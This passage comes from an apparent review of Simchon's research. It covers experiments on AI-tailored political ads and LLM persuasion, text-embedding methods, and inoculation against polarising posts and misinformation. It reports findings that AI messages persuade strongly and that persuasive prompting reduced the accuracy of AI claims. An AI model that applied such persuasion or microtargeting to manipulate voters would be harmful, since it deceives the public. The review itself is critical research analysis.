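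The design may also have hidden some of the effect. In the last two experiments, everyone read about microtargeting in the instructions, and the same people rated ads with and without the popup, which may have made them suspicious of all the ads. They also knew that the match came from a questionnaire they had agreed to fill in, which is less alarming than secret profiling. Carrella and colleagues suggest that some participants may have taken the popup as confirmation that the ad was right for them.

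Labels that disclose that AI wrote a message seem to be no more effective, according to *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2026).

### Does tailoring by AI work?

Simchon's experiments compare ads that fit the reader with ads that fit less well. A campaign could also show everyone the same good ad. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) included that comparison in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, and measured support for policies instead of opinions of the message.

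An experiment with 8,587 Americans tested messages of about 200 words that GPT-4 wrote, each on one of four issues. Some people received a message tailored to between one and nine of their own attributes, such as age, religion and party. Others received a message tailored to the wrong attributes, a generic message or no message. Compared with no message, generic messages raised support by 6.20 percentage points, correctly tailored messages by 4.83 and wrongly tailored messages by 3.12. The effect of correctly tailored messages did not differ significantly from that of generic or wrongly tailored ones, and tailoring to more attributes did not make messages more persuasive.

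On one issue, support for NATO, correctly tailored messages gained 5.62 points and wrongly tailored ones 0.96, a significant difference, but generic messages gained 8.37. Without the generic messages for comparison, tailoring would have looked like a success.

The psychologists Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz objected in a letter to the journal. Their own paper, *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz et al., 2024), had found that personalised messages from ChatGPT did have more influence than non-personalised ones, across seven studies with 1,788 people in total. In the letter, they argued that GPT-4 had not personalised the messages enough, and that simple demographics were a poor substitute for rich psychological characteristics.

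Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, accepted the first point and agreed that their result did not prove tailoring useless. On the second, they answered that demographics strongly shape political attitudes and, unlike personality scores, are data that campaigns have. They added that they had measured attitude change directly, unlike several of the studies Teeny and Matz cited, including Simchon's. Their experiment is the better guide to what a campaign would gain from demographic data, but it doesn't refute Simchon's finding because they did not test tailoring to personality.

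Later results have mostly favoured the sceptics. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, ran two experiments with about 1,800 Americans each and found no clear advantage for microtargeted messages over one generic message, though the experiments could have missed a gain of less than two points. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had a large enough sample to detect a smaller effect, with 76,977 British participants across 19 models. Personalisation added 0.43 points, and no method of personalising added more than one. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence added 2.29 points over a basic prompt.

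The main evidence that personalisation increases persuasion comes from live debates. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person. When GPT-4 knew its opponent's demographics, the odds that the opponent would agree with it more after the debate were 81.2% higher than in debates between two people without such data. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites this figure as evidence of a "consensus" that personalisation is decisive. But the figure combines the effect of personal data with the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data isolates the effect of personalisation. This comparison also favoured personalisation, but less decisively (*p* = 0.04).

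Experiments on charity appeals may explain why the findings vary. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), wrongly personalised messages consistently did worst, while correctly personalised ones brought in more donations than generic ones in only one of two studies. Much of the apparent benefit of matching may therefore reflect the harm done by mismatched messages, which a campaign can avoid by not tailoring at all.

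GPT-3, the February 2023 version of ChatGPT and the GPT-4 that Hackenburg and Margetts used are all long outdated. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, list Simchon's 2024 paper among the studies of superseded models. They found that conversations with newer models moved people more than campaign ads did. Support for making illegal immigrants eligible for in-state college tuition rose by about 20 percentage points after a chatbot conversation and by 13.5 after a campaign-style video. By June 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* had reported that AI beat elite debaters in a study that included four world champions. Newer models clearly persuade better in general, but Chen and colleagues did not test tailoring, so their results don't show whether newer models are also better at exploiting personality.

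### Simchon's views on policy

In February 2024, Simchon, Lewandowsky and Edwards presented their concerns to a wider audience in the Scientific American article *Political Ads Tailored to Voters’ Personalities Could Transform the Electoral Landscape*. They argued that targeting once took a lot of money and expertise, but generative AI had made covert manipulation accessible to bad-faith campaigns and foreign governments. They also wrote that their study showed AI "can manipulate people". This overstates the evidence, because the participants had only rated ads.

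They were doubtful about regulation because people can modify open-source models to evade the rules, fair or unbiased output is hard to define, and attempts to regulate technology companies face fierce political resistance. They preferred to help people recognise manipulation, but warned that recognising it may not be enough to resist it. The popup results, published the following January, supported that warning. Carrella and colleagues applied the lesson to the EU's AI Act, which relies heavily on transparency. Another remedy is inoculation, which warns people about a manipulation technique before they encounter it.

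In the 2024 paper, Simchon and his co-authors had also pointed out that OpenAI's rules did not forbid rewriting a message for a particular personality, so ChatGPT had no safeguard against it. They defended publishing the method, arguing that regulators and the public needed the evidence, and called for an internet that puts transparency and users' power above profit. Bernard (2024), in *Study Suggests We Should Worry About Political Microtargeting Powered by Generative AI*, noted that OpenAI prohibited custom campaign applications built on its models, but that campaigns could use other models. He thought it optimistic to expect platforms to develop effective countermeasures, and wondered whether tailored ads would keep their advantage once people got used to them.

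The larger problem with this policy agenda is that it may be wrong to focus on tailoring. In experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, the methods that made AI most persuasive also made its claims less accurate. These methods worked without personal data, so a warning about microtargeting would not protect anyone from them.

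## Return to Ben-Gurion University: a laboratory, text-analysis tools and tests of inoculation

Simchon returned to BGU in October 2023. On 26 September, he had written on Bluesky that he would start as an assistant professor in two weeks. In the same post, he announced the last paper from his dissertation, on passive verbs and the sense of control, two years after finishing the doctorate. He told the university that its psychology department was "home" and a natural choice for him as a native of Beer-Sheva, and praised the academic level he had enjoyed there as a student.

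His stated aims are more practical than those of his doctorate. He wants to find ways to prevent or at least soften anti-democratic processes online and offline. His staff page at Ben-Gurion University also lists improving psychological well-being in digital settings as a goal.

His closest collaborator on methods at BGU is Louis Teitelbaum. Simchon and Yoella Bereby-Meyer jointly supervise a master's student, Adi Bitan, according to Ben-Gurion University's *M.A. Students at our lab*. Bitan studies AI aversion, or reluctance to rely on AI, in medical decisions. In her scenarios, people choose between human doctors and a more accurate AI for the early detection of illness. She is examining whether a preference for evidence or intuition is related to this aversion, and whether encouraging people to stick to the evidence changes their choice. Simchon and Lewandowsky's group had traced the same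 contrast between evidence and intuition in congressional speeches.

As of October 2026, Ben-Gurion University's research portal listed three publications by Simchon dated that year. Two of them, a reporting checklist for language models and a meta-analysis of inoculation, are described below. In the third, which returns to the subject of his doctorate, Szachter, Simchon and colleagues analysed social media posts and found a reduced sense of agency in dissociation, a state in which people feel detached from themselves or their surroundings. Simchon also still publishes with Gilead, most recently on a study which found that power rather than status makes people more helpful.

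### Turning text into numbers

In March 2024, Simchon announced a paper with Gilead on the principles of "a psychologically informed approach to prediction models". Their 2018 contest entry, which had almost the same phrase in its title, had already used features such as spelling errors, chosen for psychological reasons. Models built this way are usually easier to interpret, though they can miss patterns that nobody thought to look for.

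The following month he announced *Data Science for Psychology: Natural Language*, an online textbook led by Teitelbaum. It covers text analysis and social media research, with example code in R, a programming language for statistics.

Teitelbaum and Simchon (2025), in *Neural text embeddings in psychological research*, go further into one of these methods. They compare three ways of using text embeddings to measure a psychological quality:

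- Distributed dictionary representation is the word-list method that Lasser and colleagues had used to score fact-speaking and belief-speaking.
- Contextualised construct representation replaces the word list with whole sentences, such as items from a psychological questionnaire.
- Correlational anchored vectors are a new method of their own.

A small example shows why embeddings are useful. Take three invented sentences, again with only two numbers in each embedding: "I can't stop worrying" at (3, 4), "My mind keeps racing" at (4, 3) and "We sold the car" at (4, −3). Each embedding has a length of 5, so the cosine similarities between the first sentence and the other two are:

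$$\frac{3\times4+4\times3}{5\times5}=0.96 \qquad\qquad \frac{3\times4+4\times(-3)}{5\times5}=0$$

The first sentence shares no words with the other two, so a count of shared words would treat both pairs as equally different. A list of anxiety words such as "anxious" and "nervous" would score all three sentences zero. Embeddings can detect the resemblance because words used in similar contexts get similar numbers.

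*embedplyr* (Teitelbaum, 2025) introduces an R package for working with embeddings. Teitelbaum, its sole author, thanks Simchon for early feedback. He gives an example that uses real embeddings to place texts on a scale between two word lists. A text that lines up with "anxious", "overwhelmed", "nervous" and "stressed" scores 1, and one that lines up with "relaxed", "calm" and "mellow" scores 0.

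| Text | Words from either list | Anxiety score |
|---|---|---|
| "yesterday I took my dog for a walk" | 0 | 0.210 |
| "I slept all day and cried in the evening" | 0 | 0.338 |
| "I kept thinking of all the things I needed to do" | 0 | 0.354 |

Teitelbaum made up the sentences to represent a healthy person, a depressed person and an anxious person, so they illustrate the method without testing it. The depressed and anxious sentences have nearly the same score. In this example, at least, the scale separates both from the healthy one much better than it separates them from each other.

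Averaging word embeddings would probably score "I'm not anxious at all" as anxious. Embeddings from large language models should work better on such sentences because they take the surrounding words into account. But Teitelbaum and Simchon argue that the simpler word embeddings may carry over better from one kind of text to another when researchers compare them by cosine similarity. This would help research like Lasser's, which applied the same word lists to tweets and news articles.

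The package works with both kinds. It can also load embeddings trained on fiction from a single decade, such as 1800 to 1810. These are one way to deal with changes in word meanings, which make it harder to compare modern and nineteenth-century speeches in Congress.

Simchon also co-wrote *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, a five-page comment published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in July 2026. It has 81 authors, so it is weak evidence of his own views. His co-authors include Van Bavel, who also worked with him on the troll paper, and Argyle and Horta Ribeiro, who both worked on AI persuasion experiments. Simchon's ad experiments show why reporting matters, since readers know that GPT-3 and ChatGPT received different prompts only because the paper reported the prompts.

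### Inoculation against divisive posts

Warning people about targeted ads as they appeared had barely helped. In *Inoculation reduces social media engagement with affectively polarized content*, Smith, Simchon and colleagues (2025) instead tried inoculating people against posts that insult political opponents. Fintan Smith, the first author, was affiliated with both Bristol and the polling company YouGov. The project began in Bristol, with the first data collected in March 2022, and ended after Simchon returned to BGU.

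They made a short video about "hate pushers" who spread divisive content to damage democracy. It explained scapegoating, personal attacks and emotional language, using made-up posts about "people in red ties" and "people in blue ties". A control group watched a video about the British political system. Both groups then saw two headlines that agreed with their own side on Brexit, one of which insulted the other side, and rated how likely they were to click on or share each.

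For the second experiment, the researchers added words from the polarisation list in *Troll and divide* to the video and the insulting headlines. For the third, they switched to the American abortion debate, using a written inoculation and real headlines, and inserted a polarised word into some of the headlines.

The last three experiments tested whether inoculation changes what people write. Participants watched a video and then either gave their views on abortion or replied to a hostile post from the other side. The researchers used embeddings to measure how close each text was to the affective part of the polarisation list.

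| Participants | Topic | What the researchers measured | Share of variation explained by inoculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 760 in Britain | Brexit | Willingness to click or share | about 1% |
| 864 in Britain | Brexit | Willingness to click or share | about 1% |
| 1,652 in the US | Abortion | Willingness to like or share | about 3% |
| 599 in the US | Abortion | Polarised language in an opinion | no significant effect |
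| 645 in the US | Abortion | Polarised language in a reply | no significant effect |
| 634 in the US | Abortion | Polarised language in an opinion | no significant effect |

The effects on clicking and sharing are small. In Britain, the video reduced engagement with both insulting and non-insulting headlines, with no significant difference between them, which was not what the researchers wanted. Smith and colleagues recognise this as a possible problem, because a healthy democracy needs people to share political arguments that don't insult anyone. Inoculation worked better against the insulting headlines only in the American experiment.

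Participants may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find, since anyone who has just watched a video about hate pushers knows which answer looks good. The researchers cite earlier work in which people's stated willingness to share correlated at 0.44 with actual sharing. The ratings are therefore some guide to behaviour, but the video may still have changed them more than it would change what people actually share.

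For the writing experiments, Smith and colleagues suggest that the video focused too much on what other people post and never made clear that the viewer could be a hate pusher too. People may also choose their words more carefully when they know researchers will read them. The measure could also be part of the problem, because averaging the embeddings of 80 or more words, all about abortion, probably gives most texts similar scores, and a few more or fewer insults might not noticeably change them.

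### Better judgement or more distrust?

There is a similar dispute about inoculation against misinformation. Many studies reported that inoculated people spotted more misleading items, but people can do that either by getting better at telling misleading news from reliable news or by starting to distrust everything.

Signal detection theory, which grew out of research on radar operators in the Second World War, separates the two:

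$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H)+z(F)]$$

Here *H* is the share of misleading items that a person calls misleading, and *F* is the share of reliable items that they wrongly call misleading. The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. A higher *d′* means better discrimination, and a lower *c* means a greater readiness to call anything misleading. With invented numbers:

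| | Misleading items called misleading | Reliable items called misleading | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 30% | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| After, if people only become more distrustful | 75% | 46% | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| After, if people only become better judges | 75% | 17% | 1.6 | 0.1 |

A study that reported only the first column would find the same improvement in both cases.

In *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford describes a serious challenge to inoculation research. In 2023, Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham applied signal detection to existing inoculation studies and found that participants had become more sceptical of news in general, but no better at telling true from false. The following year, another group found the same pattern in its own data.

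Simchon, Zipori and colleagues responded to the 2023 critique, which had covered eight studies, by reanalysing 33 experiments with 37,025 participants in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (2025). Simchon wrote the paper with Tomer Zipori, Teitelbaum, Lewandowsky and the Cambridge psychologist Sander van der Linden, a leading proponent of inoculation, and credited Zipori and Teitelbaum with "the heavy lifting and computational analysis". Their hierarchical Bayesian model estimates an overall effect while allowing the effect to differ between experiments. Both games and videos improved people's ability to distinguish reliable from unreliable news, and neither made them generally more sceptical or more credulous.

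Stafford praises the open data, open code and preregistration, but notes that all the experiments came from the proponents' extended research group. If the experiments share a flaw, such as test items that are too obviously misleading, adding more experiments like them won't help. He became more inclined to believe that inoculation works, but still wanted an explanation for the independent group's contrary result. His view seems about right, since the meta-analysis is good evidence against the claim that these experiments show only distrust, but can't show that people would do as well with material chosen by someone else.

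It also doesn't resolve the problem in Smith's British experiments. Those headlines were not meant to be true or false, so being good at spotting unreliable news would not help anyone decide which to share.

### Lasting effects and real social media

Even if inoculation improves judgement, the improvement may fade. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five longitudinal experiments with 11,759 participants. A written message that protected readers against misinformation about climate science had an effect of 0.74 standard deviations at first, 0.38 after eight days and 0.28 after 29 days. An inoculation game had a similar initial effect (0.78), but after nine days it had fallen to 0.24 and was no longer statistically significant. Videos could also remain effective for a month.

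How long the effect lasted depended mainly on how well people remembered the lesson, which suggests that repeating it could help. In the experiment with the written message, the effect after 29 days was 0.48 among people who read it twice, but this was not statistically significantly different from the effect among those who read it once. Smith and colleagues also propose top-up doses, perhaps triggered when someone encounters posts full of polarised words. That would require platforms that profit from engagement to cooperate.

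In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) tested whether people use what they have learned from inoculation when nobody asks them to. They had 3,832 people scroll through a simulated feed and interrupted them with either a video about emotional manipulation or an unrelated one. The inoculation video reduced sharing of manipulative posts only when the feed consisted entirely of artificial posts designed around that technique. It had no reliable effect on likes or shares when the feed contained real tweets or also included artificial posts using other techniques.

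The real tweets were a slightly unfair test because emotional language is not always manipulative, so a viewer who had understood the video might reasonably share an emotional tweet. But this does not explain the failure with the mixed artificial posts, which included clear cases of emotional manipulation.

Van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues have since tested inoculation on Instagram. For *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (2026), they showed a 19-second video about emotional manipulation to 375,597 British users aged 18 to 34. They later polled some of these users, and a control group, about a made-up headline. Of the 403 people who answered in each group, 60% of those who had seen the video correctly identified emotional manipulation, compared with 38% of the controls. Five months later, the gap was still 22 percentage points.

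This is an encouraging reply to both criticisms, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the numbers. Instagram's advertising tools did not allow proper random assignment. The researchers polled only people who had watched at least half of the video, who were probably already more interested in the subject, and only about 1% of those invited answered. The people who answered five months later were probably not the same ones, and far fewer came from the treatment group (244) than from the control group (432).

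The poll also measured whether people recognised a technique, whereas Wang's participants had to decide for themselves what to share. Van der Linden and colleagues do report one behaviour, clicking a link to learn more. People who had seen the video were about three times as likely to click, although only 0.31% did so. Because the poll used a single manipulative headline, with no reliable one for comparison, it cannot show whether people's judgement improved or they simply became more suspicious. The researchers rely on Simchon's meta-analysis to make that distinction.
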